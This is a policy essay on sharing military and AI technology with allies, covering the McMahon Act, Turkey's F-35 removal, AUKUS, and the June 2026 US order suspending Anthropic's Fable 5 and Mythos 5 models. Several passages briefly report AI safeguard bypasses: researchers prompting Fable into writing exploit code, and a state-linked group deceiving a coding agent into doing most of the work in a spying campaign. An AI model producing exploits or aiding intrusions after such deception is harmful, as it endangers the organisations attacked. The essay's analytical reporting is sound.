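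Even this estimate does not measure the harm done by admitting the British, because Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at Los Alamos, independently told Soviet intelligence about implosion, though in less detail. Keeping every foreigner out would have stopped Fuchs but not Hall, and the Americans would have lost more than twenty scientists, including James Tuck, who helped develop the explosive lenses for implosion.

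### The McMahon Act and the British bomb

In the summer of 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, or McMahon Act, which barred the government from sharing information about bomb design and production with any foreign country. The arrest that March of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had given Soviet agents uranium samples in Canada, had hardened opinion against sharing. Most members of Congress did not know about the Quebec Agreement, and Senator Brien McMahon later told Churchill that the act would not have passed if they had.

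A British report in 1941 had helped start the American project by persuading American officials that a bomb was feasible, but Britain now had to work without American help. Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin told colleagues in October 1946 that Britain needed a bomb with a Union Jack on it, so that no future foreign secretary would be talked to as his American counterpart had just talked to him. A small group of ministers secretly approved a British bomb project in January 1947. Britain tested its first bomb off Australia in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb with a yield of more than a million tons of TNT in November 1957.

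By then, the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, and President Eisenhower wanted to pool scientific effort with the British. In 1958 Congress allowed the exchange of weapon designs with allies that had made "substantial progress" on their own, and only Britain qualified. The condition made some sense as a security measure, since the United States would give away little that the ally could not eventually work out. But an ally had to make that progress without American help before it could receive any. France, which tested a bomb in 1960, had already decided not to rely on it.

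The best argument for the cut-off is that it probably kept two Soviet spies from seeing much more of the American work on better bombs, though Congress could not have known this in 1946. Fuchs returned to Britain that June and became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, the British atomic research centre, where he kept spying until 1949. Donald Maclean handled atomic matters at the British embassy in Washington until 1948. However, the act could not take back what Fuchs had already passed on, and Britain still had the bomb by 1952.

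The cut-off also wasted the alliance's time and money. British scientists spent years solving problems that Los Alamos had already solved. In late 1949, the two governments discussed merging much of their work, with most of the bombs to be made in America, but Fuchs's arrest helped end the talks. After 1958, Britain adapted an American warhead for its own use and then bought American missiles for its submarines. Helping Britain gave Washington far more influence over the British bomb than refusing had. In June 2026, an American licensing order similarly cut allies off from some AI models.

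### Turkey and the F-35

Turkey joined the F-35 programme in 1999, became a development partner in 2002 with a contribution of $175 million, and planned to buy 100 aircraft, according to bianet's *Turkey may finally get F-35s a decade after it turned to Russia*. It also wanted long-range air defences, but failed to agree terms with Western suppliers and bought the S-400 system from Russia for about $2.5 billion. The first parts arrived on 12 July 2019, and five days later Washington announced that it was removing Turkey from the programme. The Pentagon feared that the S-400's radars would observe the F-35 in daily use and let Russia learn how to detect it. Turkey proposed a joint technical group to examine the risk, but Washington refused.

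Turkish firms made more than 900 parts for the F-35, and American officials said the firms would lose over $9 billion in expected work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Turkey (Türkiye)* (2026). Six F-35s that Turkey had paid for are still in storage in the United States. Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme also caused problems for the programme. In May 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that the programme had found new sources for 1,005 Turkish parts, but that production of 15 key parts was still too slow (Duvar English's *Turkey's suspension from F-35 program 'likely to compound production risks'*).

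Turkey instead ordered 20 Eurofighter Typhoons from Britain in October 2025 under a $10.7 billion contract, with deliveries from 2030 to 2033, according to the Polish research institute OSW. It is also developing its own fighter, the Kaan, and hopes to have the first ones ready by 2028 or 2029. Turkey still depends on the United States for the Kaan, because current versions use an American engine. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly notified Congress that it meant to let Turkey buy about 80 of these engines.

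On 1 December 2026 Trump said Turkey had agreed to give up the S-400s and would get the F-35, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump says Türkiye willing to give up S-400s for F-35s* reported. Neither government had confirmed a transfer or a delivery date. A 2019 law requires the administration to certify that Turkey no longer has the system or anything associated with it, and that it has given credible assurances not to take it back. Moving the missiles to another site while keeping ownership would not be enough, according to bianet. Russia must also agree, because it claims a right to approve retransfers of its missiles, as the United States does for American weapons. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov has said Moscow could accept a transfer to a "friendly third country".

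One candidate is the United Arab Emirates, where the Congressional Research Service thinks the missiles might raise new questions about the security of American technology. Israel opposes the sale because it is the only country in the Middle East with the F-35. Turkey wants a deal before Democrats take control of Congress on 3 January, according to The Times of Israel's *Trump says Turkey agreed to scrap Russian S-400s* (2026).

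Removing Turkey from the F-35 program kept the aircraft away from a Russian radar in Turkish hands, which was the stated purpose. The removal worked slowly, if at all, as pressure on Turkey, which kept the S-400s for at least seven years. It might have worked faster if Turkey had needed the F-35 more urgently.

### Auditing what allies do with American weapons

Turkey bought the S-400 openly, but an ally that breaks its promises less openly may escape notice because American checks are limited. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) examined these checks for weapons that the US government itself had transferred. More than 100 countries have received such weapons or services. By February 2025 the Defense Department was tracking over 150 incidents that might have broken the terms of a transfer. Since 2019 the State Department had reported three violations to Congress, and it could not show that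 it had determined whether the law required it to report the others.

American officials at embassies do most of the checking. They must check ordinary equipment at least once a quarter, often while visiting a base for another reason. They inventory the most sensitive items by serial number once a year and inspect the storage. These checks can find a missing pair of night-vision goggles or a missile container with a broken seal. They were not meant to detect whether an ally uses a weapon for a forbidden purpose, as the GAO pointed out in 2022. The department learned of 12 of the tracked incidents from news reports or social media, and of 15 from the recipients.

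These figures do not measure how often allies cheat. Many of the incidents may be trivial, such as poor storage, and a country that reports its own losses will look worse than one that hides them. Inspections can also improve with more staff. In Ukraine, early reviews found serious gaps in the tracking of sensitive weapons, but later ones found marked improvement after the United States added staff, according to The Intercept (2025).

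### The AUKUS exemption

In 2021 Australia, Britain and the United States formed AUKUS, a partnership to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines and develop other military technology together. Its supporters complained that American licensing slowed the work. On 1 September 2024 the State Department began letting approved companies and agencies in the three countries exchange most weapons, technical data and related services without individual ITAR licences. The Australian government estimated that this would cover more than 70 percent of the American defence exports to Australia that had needed one.

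Washington first required Australia and Britain to have controls comparable to its own. Australia passed a law under which it can be a crime to give controlled technology to certain foreigners inside the country without a permit, similar to the American deemed-export rule. In exchange for free trade with the United States, Australia thus tightened controls on sharing technology with other foreigners, including colleagues in Australian universities.

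The exemption excludes a long list of technologies, including missile-regime items, naval nuclear propulsion, and some stealth technology and manufacturing know-how. The guidance unit in the earlier example would still need a licence. These exclusions fit the Bucy Report's priorities, but they also cover some of the technology that the three countries most want to develop together. Approval within the Defense Department can add further delay. Several offices may have to agree before the department can release a sensitive technology to an ally, and by May 2026 it said it had carried out 26 of 33 planned reforms to this process (GAO, 2026).

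### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting the technology and infrastructure behind AI. The partners were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. All belong to Pax Silica, an American initiative launched in December 2025 to secure supplies for the AI industry. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign the following week, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Dutch participation would matter because ASML, which makes the machines used to produce advanced chips, is based in the Netherlands.

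The full text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), covers the protection of sensitive technology and infrastructure. The technology includes goods, software, materials and knowledge whose theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. The infrastructure includes ports, power supplies and data networks. The signatories affirm that protecting both is "a shared endeavor" and resolve to set up working groups. The State Department has proposed five, including one on security.

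The declaration does not appear to be legally binding. It contains no list of controlled items, deadline, penalty or duty to consult before an export. It could still be useful without legal force, since CoCom was not based on a treaty either. But CoCom had detailed lists, and its members could block one another's exports, as Johnson explained. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, leaves each decision to the exporting country. The San Francisco signatories have so far agreed on less than either group did, though their working groups could still produce a list.

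The signatories would have to agree on who the hostile actors are. Israel's account stresses preventing leaks of technological knowledge, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*. But the declaration does not mention China, and India operates the same Russian S-400 system that got Turkey removed from the F-35 programme. China's foreign ministry said it opposed "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The declaration is probably vague partly because that makes it easier for such a mixed group to sign.

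### Ukrainian battlefield data

Ukraine, better known for receiving weapons, now supplies combat data that its allies lack. Its drones and sensors have recorded years of fighting, and developers can use this data to train AI models that recognise tanks or guide drones. In January 2026 the new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, called the data one of Ukraine's "cards" in negotiations (The Independent, *Ukraine offers valuable wartime combat data to allies*). That month Ukraine also opened a secure "Dataroom", built with the American software company Palantir, where Ukrainian firms could train their models (Gosselin-Malo (2026), *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*). On 12 March Fedorov announced that allies would also get access to battlefield data (The Straits Times, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*).

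Ukraine is sharing its battlefield data, but with more restrictions than some reports suggest. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) describes the terms for Britain, the first foreign country to use the training platform, Avengers AI Labs. The platform holds more than five million labelled battlefield images, and Ukraine removes identifying details and delays the release of new material to protect its troops. British companies work inside a secure system and cannot download the underlying data. The British defence ministry has invited up to a dozen companies to submit proposals. Private companies may also get data in other ways. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that in June the firm Enabled Intelligence was preparing to train models on 500,000 hours of Ukrainian drone footage.

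In return, Britain has promised Ukraine help from British universities, researchers and technology companies, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. Shortly before the deal, Britain also agreed to let the manufacturer MBDA release classified information on the British components of the SCALP missile so that Ukraine can assemble it. Each side therefore gives the other something it could not quickly produce alone.

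In the agreement they signed on 24 August, the two leaders said they would extend its results to other trusted allies "by mutual agreement", which resembles retransfer consent. But the UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* also states that it creates no legal obligations. The ban on downloads protects the images well enough, but it protects what a model learns from them less, because a company that trains a model to recognise tanks presumably has to take the model away before it can put it in a drone. After that, Ukraine depends on British export controls and on whatever its contracts with the companies provide.

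## Rights to use a system that stays on the owner's computers

The British companies that train models on Ukraine's battlefield images have hosted access, which means they use the system over a network while it stays on computers its owner controls. Most people use the leading AI models the same way. A customer sends a request, and the developer's computers run the model and send back the answer. The customer never receives the weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, so cannot run it elsewhere.

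### What the owner controls and what the user keeps

The owner of a hosted model can decide who gets an account, record every request and close an account within hours. A state that sells a guidance unit, by contrast, relies on end-user certificates and occasional inspections to find out where it went. A user who loses access to a hosted model has no copy to keep running, whereas an air force that loses American support can keep flying until its spare parts run out.

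The owner can also limit what the system does for each kind of user. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released one underlying model in two versions in June 2026. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, for a small number of vetted organisations that defend computer systems, had fewer. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor traffic to Fable and block anything that looks like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who gets past them will probably reach something harmless. OpenAI grades access similarly in Daybreak, its cyber defence programme. CyberScoop reports that most defenders start with Daybreak Blue, a model with relaxed safeguards for finding flaws and checking repairs, while Daybreak Red offers a model trained to test and exploit flaws.

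An owner can enforce limits on a system's purpose only to the extent that it knows what the user is doing. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state got Anthropic's coding agent to help with a spying campaign by falsely describing the work as defensive security testing, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in the campaign, which targeted about thirty organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic detected the misuse, as the maker of a stolen missile could hardly have done, but only after some of the break-ins had succeeded.

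Monitoring can also expose honest users' sensitive information to the supplier. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A defence ministry that uses such a model to look for weaknesses in its own software would therefore leave a record of any weaknesses it finds with a foreign company.

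A user whose account is closed keeps the answers the model has already given, such as a description of a software flaw or code to attack it. A rival can also train its own model on a large number of answers, a method called distillation. Users also learn which requests work, how to spot a false finding and how to organise the repairs. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists better expertise among NATO's multinational teams as one of the benefits of the company's tools. Most of that skill would carry over to another company's model, but it would not teach anyone to build one.

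### Project Glasswing and the order of 12 June

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in early April 2026. It gave roughly 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, so they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had an equally capable model. By early June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June the company announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and required each to meet its security standards before getting access. The new members reportedly included Samsung and NATO (9to5Mac 2026, citing the Financial Times).

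As the earlier illustration suggested, access limited to 200 organisations may well leak within a year. But Anthropic was offering defenders a head start, because it expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to twelve months. A leak late in that period would have done less harm than one at the beginning.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 that Friday afternoon, it received a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality as they logged in, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

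The letter did not explain the government's concern in any detail. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but other researchers could check its claim because it named eight models, most of them available to the public.

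Some users apparently kept access to a Mythos model during the shutdown. Techzine reported that Anthropic had not explained who qualified, and that ENISA, the European Union's cyber agency, did not qualify. ENISA had been invited to join Glasswing but was then told that access was no longer possible.

### Who got Mythos 5 back

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It did not mention Fable 5. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* cites a Semafor report that more than 100 American companies and agencies would regain access to Mythos 5. A French engineer at an exempt American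 bank could therefore use Mythos 5, but the French government still needed a licence.

The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. The practical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

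Only American organisations appear to have had Mythos 5 back when the controls ended, though accounts differ. In its statement of 30 June, Anthropic said that Fable 5 would return to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 had returned to "a set of US organizations", and the company was still coordinating with the government about the other Glasswing members, at home and abroad. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) gives the same account. Some press reports treat the lifting of the controls as the return of both models, and a short notice that Anthropic posted on 1 July says that access to both "is now restored". The notice does not name any recipients, so it is weak evidence that foreign members regained access that day.

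If so, the foreign members were still waiting after Anthropic no longer needed a licence to serve them. The company was still clearing access with Washington. OpenAI accepted a similar arrangement without an order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, and that it agreed. An ally deciding whether it can depend on a hosted model therefore has to consider informal requests as well as the law.

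### Whether using a model is an export

American export law covers items that leave the country and technology that somebody releases to a foreigner. When a Canadian sends a question to a model in Virginia and gets an answer, it is not obvious that either has happened.

The Commerce Department cited two sources of authority. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The dual-use regulations also let the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence when an export might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking ability gave the department some factual basis for concern about those services, but found no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreign person.

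This conflicted with the department's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which it told companies that remote use of software is not an export if the provider does not transfer technology or source code. The cloud-computing industry had relied on this advice for years, and the opinions were still on the department's website in June 2026.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the department's problem in more detail. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Under a 2016 rule, the mere possibility of access to a technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. A Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its weights, design or source code. The government could reply that a determined user can extract much of the model through distillation. But the regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run,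 from deemed exports, even though a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct source code from it. The strength of that comparison depends on how much of a model a user can reconstruct from its answers.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein offers another theory: some individual answers might be controlled technology, for example if they contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. Giving a user such an answer would clearly be a release. But the June letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make.

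Anthropic had a possible defence of its own, because the regulations do not cover software that the public can freely obtain. But this defence is hard to reconcile with the argument that using Fable does not release the software to anyone. If users do not receive the software, opening Fable to the public does not publish it.

On the rules as they stood, the case against the order looks stronger. There is still a case for giving the government such a power, because a hostile agency could use a model to break into a power company without having the model's weights, and a law written around the transfer of blueprints misses this danger. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would cover remote use of controlled items. The department had argued for the bill, which is awkward for its claim that it already had the power. The bill was not law in late November, and it will lapse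 if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January. Even if it were enacted, the department might still have to show that an AI model is a controlled item.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a judge in Washington to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was integral to its product, and that the government had exceeded its powers under the export-control statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that sanctions law protects the free flow of information. The court does not appear to have ruled on the merits. The department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and courts usually decline to rule on an order that no longer has any effect. In November,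 WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) still described the department's authority over remote access as unclear.

### What it would cost allies to do without

Woodward and Rogoyski, like many people in allied countries, concluded from the events of June that access to the best models is a privilege that the producing state grants and can end in days "without regard to alliances". The usual remedy is sovereign AI, which a country can build, or at least run, without another state's permission.

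Training the most capable AI models is very expensive, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. If a government can just afford to train such a model today and keeps its budget fixed, in three years that budget would cover an eighth of the cost at the lower growth rate and about a forty-third at the higher rate. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for these models. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for a few very large AI computing centres, shortly after Microsoft said it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in a single financial year.

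Woodward and Rogoyski think that only a handful of states can build their own leading models, but that many more can run models on domestic computers and control the data that goes into them. A country without its own leading model would normally need an open-weight model to do this, one whose weights anyone may download, and the best of these now tend to come from Chinese companies. Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend that allies pool their resources and negotiate guarantees of access.

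A guarantee would probably be the cheapest of these measures. The United States could promise to give named allied agencies a period of notice, or to treat them no worse than American agencies during an emergency. It could still break that promise, as any supplier of spare parts could. But in June it had not promised anything, and an allied government had no better claim to Mythos 5 than any other foreigner.

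### Whether the June order was justified

The government had to consider a serious danger, since Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. When officials hear on a Friday that someone has got around the safeguards on its sister model, they cannot know by Monday how much the method makes possible. Access to a hosted model can be restored after an outage, but a successful attack on a hospital network cannot be undone. The ability to suspend access is an advantage of hosting a model over selling weapons, and a government that refuses ever to use it gives up much of the reason for keeping the model at home.

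The delay also did limited damage to allied defences. Woodward and Rogoyski, who criticise dependence on American models, accept that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords. An agency can fix those without Mythos 5. Both critics expect the danger of losing access to grow as the models improve.

Nationality is much harder to defend as the test. A way around the safeguards works as well for an American criminal as for a Russian officer, and a Russian officer could use an American's account. If Anthropic had been able to carry out the order exactly, everyone in the United States with the right papers could still have exploited the flaw, while the British government would have lost access. Anthropic says that Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, so the order would have excluded some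 of the people best placed to help. The new classifier eventually dealt with the problem more directly by restricting the particular behaviour.

Chatham House called the American approach "volatile". What allies use so far shows little sign that this approach is driving them away, though the charge is plausible. At a NATO technology conference in Izmir, Turkey, on 17 November, OpenAI announced an arrangement to give NATO access to the Daybreak cybersecurity tools. They will go to the agency that runs the alliance's communications and computer networks, whose director-general, Dylan Browne, called such models "a generational leap in cybersecurity", according to The Straits Times' *Defence alliance NATO partners with OpenAI on cybersecurity*. OpenAI says that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens in a month. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. The figure shows heavy use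 but doesn't measure the benefit, since a model that checks the same code repeatedly uses tokens each time.

The national and European agencies that also have access provide better evidence. ENISA, which had lost its place in Glasswing, used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions rely on, and developers have fixed all four. Poland's computer emergency team used them to help find six flaws in the operating system of MikroTik routers, and confirmed that the manufacturer's repairs stopped attacks it had already observed. In a review of 27 software projects with several companies' models, maintainers confirmed 95 percent of the 88 possible flaws they assessed. These results come from OpenAI's account of its own product, though the repairs and the European report are public. France, Germany and Ukraine also have access, and in September OpenAI committed $1 billion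 to subsidised Daybreak access, training and support for essential services in the United States and abroad, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

Hosted access probably made NATO an easier customer to accept, because OpenAI can let a NATO agency use a leading hacking model and cut off access if something goes wrong. A developer would be very unlikely to give the weights of such a model to all 32 member governments. They include Turkey, which Washington removed from the F-35 programme because of a Russian radar.

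NATO and ENISA are therefore still relying on American models, despite the June restrictions. Governments take years to change suppliers, so five months is too short to judge whether they will switch. Moving from Anthropic to OpenAI does not protect them against another order, because Washington restricted both companies' models in the same month. An ally that wants protection needs a model it can run itself, even a weaker one. If enough allies pay for that, the United States will have less influence over what they do with AI, much as it had little influence over the British bomb after 1946.

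### Renting chips under the AI Diffusion Rule

A company can also rent the computers that run AI models. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent time on the same chips in a data centre in another country.

Someone who trains a model on rented chips gets the model's weights and can copy them home when the lease ends, whereas someone who uses Mythos 5 over the internet gets only its answers. The owner of the chips also may not see what the customer is computing. Cutting off the customer prevents further training on those chips, but the customer keeps any weights already copied.

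In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) calls it a "tiered, risk-based framework". The top tier was 18 close allies and partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, which could buy chips with few limits. The bottom tier was China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes, which could get almost none. Every other country was in the middle tier and was generally limited to about 50,000 chips through 2027, though small orders did not count and approved companies could exceed the limit. An approved American cloud company had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country.

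The middle tier was a diplomatic problem from the start. It included Israel, Singapore and several NATO members, among them Poland and Portugal, so the rule treated some countries that the United States was bound by treaty to defend as places from which chips might leak. Its defenders could answer that this was sometimes true, and that an early limit is easier to enforce than a later withdrawal because a large data centre built in the wrong country takes years to move.

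In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. It said that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The Harvard Law Review essay dates the rescission to that announcement, but the rule was not formally removed until November 2026. The text removing it says that the rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

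### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies rented chips in Southeast Asia. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation told the Hindustan Times that this had been a key route to computing power for many Chinese AI laboratories (*US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*). He pointed to Thailand, where the White House says the Chinese company Moonshot used advanced Nvidia servers to train its Kimi K3 model. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, also drew attention. It had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, and it denies diverting chips to China.

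On 16 November the Commerce Department released a rule to close this route, and it took effect three days later. The announcement described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale took as a sign of disagreement within the government. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen such a rule written outside the department. Fedasiuk recalled that the department's lawyers had once considered controls on rented computing power and concluded that the department lacked the authority to impose them.

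Under the rule, a company needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre in any country if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places also count. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip power. A chip's score is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 does about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The limit therefore equals about 750 H100s, the figure TechCrunch gave, or about 330 of the newer B200s.

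That limit is low by industry standards, but a company could still do a lot within it. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on the H800, a version of the H100 made for China. With 750 similar chips, the same work would take about five months. The limit covers data centres that pool their resources across a network, so an owner cannot get around it by splitting one large cluster between two buildings. A Chinese company could perhaps rent smaller amounts from several unconnected centres, but these would be more useful for running finished models than for training a large one.

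The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a data centre in Johor that serves local banks starts renting more than the permitted amount of computing power to a Chinese company, the change of use counts as a transfer that needs a licence, even if the operator did not import the chips. Operators that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Suppliers must ask data centres who their customers are and who owns those customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers computing that an intermediary uses to train or supply a model for a Chinese company.

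One exemption lets Chinese companies rent any amount of computing power for systems that only recommend products or content, such as the next video in an app, as long as the supplier reports it. This looks easy to abuse, because the same chips can train a language model and an inspector who sees busy servers cannot tell which task they are running.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their purpose, because the government sees a higher risk of diversion there. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says that the United Arab Emirates also faces a licence requirement, with an exception for approved organisations. It also says that Israeli chip designers cannot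 qualify for one of the rule's easier routes to manufacture, and will face immediate disruption unless they already have approval. Thailand is a treaty ally of the United States, and Israel, Singapore and the Emirates had all signed the San Francisco Declaration the day before the rule came out.

The exception for American companies gives the government better records, since it can demand reports from them and punish them at home. The exception also gives these companies an advantage over local competitors. A Malaysian company that wants to build a data centre must apply for a licence and wait, while an American company building one in Malaysia can take delivery of the chips. Partners who already suspect that American security policy serves American business will notice this. Nvidia had lobbied against limits on remote access, arguing that they would backfire on the United States, according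 to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Nvidia would lose business under such limits, but customers who cannot get American chips do have a reason to look for others.

The November rule has a firmer legal basis than the June order in one respect, because chips are physical items that the United States has long controlled, and export licences ordinarily set conditions on their use. The department has a weaker legal basis for licensing the service that a foreign data centre provides with chips it already owns. WilmerHale noted that the rule departs from the earlier advice on cloud computing, and that Congress had not passed the bill that would have changed the law. When the department removed the Diffusion Rule, it also deleted the specific control on the weights of advanced models, so the regulations now have detailed limits on rented chips but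 no equivalent entry for the models that people train on them.

Fedasiuk welcomed the rule but said that everything would depend on enforcement. Officials have to find out who is behind a shell company renting servers in São Paulo or Jakarta, and they will often depend on the servers' owner to tell them. According to The Tech Portal, Reuters had reported on 12 November that Chinese AI companies were hurrying to secure overseas computing capacity before a rule arrived. A customer that loses access to rented servers will still have any model it has already finished training.

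## Copying from hardware, published weights and model outputs

A rival that has captured, downloaded or used a product can sometimes copy the technology without an insider or a licence. What the rival gains depends on how much of the know-how the product reveals and how hard the product is to reproduce.

### The Soviet copy of the B-29

During the Second World War the United States refused to give the Soviet Union its most advanced bomber, the B-29. But in 1944 three B-29s made emergency landings near Vladivostok during raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews and kept the aircraft. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the bomber. Tupolev's engineers took one apart, flew another and kept the third intact as a reference.

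By the usual account, some 900 Soviet factories and institutes helped copy the B-29. American aluminium sheet came in fractions of an inch and Soviet sheet in millimetres, so the engineers had to recalculate the strength of one part after another. They used a Soviet engine descended from American engines that the Soviet Union had made under licence in the 1930s. The copy, the Tu-4, was about one percent heavier than the original. It first flew in May 1947, 23 months after Stalin's order. Boeing had taken about 25 months from the contract for the first B-29 prototypes to their first flight.

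So the copy took nearly as long as the same stage of the original, much as with the atomic bomb. Copying still saved the Soviet Union time, because Soviet industry could not yet make the radar, pressurised cabins and remote-controlled guns of a bomber like the B-29, and had to learn how. Soviet factories built about 850 Tu-4s by 1952, and in October 1951 one of them dropped an atomic bomb in a test. That autumn, MiG-15s over Korea forced American B-29s to fly mostly at night. The Soviet Union had got a 1944 bomber about five years late, when jets were making it obsolete. Even so, a Tu-4 could reach American cities on a one-way flight, and the United States spent heavily on radar and interceptors to stop it.

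### Shahed drones made in Russia

Russia copied an Iranian drone much faster because Iran helped. In September 2022 Russia began attacking Ukraine with the Shahed-136, a cheap propeller-driven drone that flies to set coordinates and explodes. Documents leaked to the Washington Post in 2023 described a plan to build 6,000 of them by September 2025 at a plant in Alabuga, about 900 kilometres east of Moscow. Iran would first send drones in pieces for Russian workers to assemble. The plant would then make the airframes itself, and finally almost the whole drone. Iran also supplied the technical documents and trained Russian staff. The plant was assembling drones by mid-2023 and reportedly reached its target about a year early. In 2025 Ukrainian intelligence estimated that Russia was making roughly 2,700 Shahed-type drones a month.

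The Shahed is also far simpler than a B-29, so Iran's help does not explain the whole difference. The United States copied the drone without Iran's help. In 2025 the Arizona company SpektreWorks presented a drone closely modelled on the Shahed, and American forces had sent some to the Middle East by December. Iran's help may therefore have saved Russia only months on the design, but it gave Russia a working production process, which mattered more because Russia wanted thousands of drones.

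Complex hardware is harder to copy from a captured example. In December 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170, a stealthy reconnaissance drone, and Iran has since flown drones of the same shape. No public evidence shows that these drones match the original's stealth or sensors.

### Strong encryption

Software is different because a copy costs almost nothing and works as well as the original. Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and American companies could generally export only products with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher used borrowed computers to try keys for eight days until he could read a message protected by the export version of Netscape's web browser. The version sold to Americans had a 128-bit key, which has about 300 trillion trillion times as many possible values.

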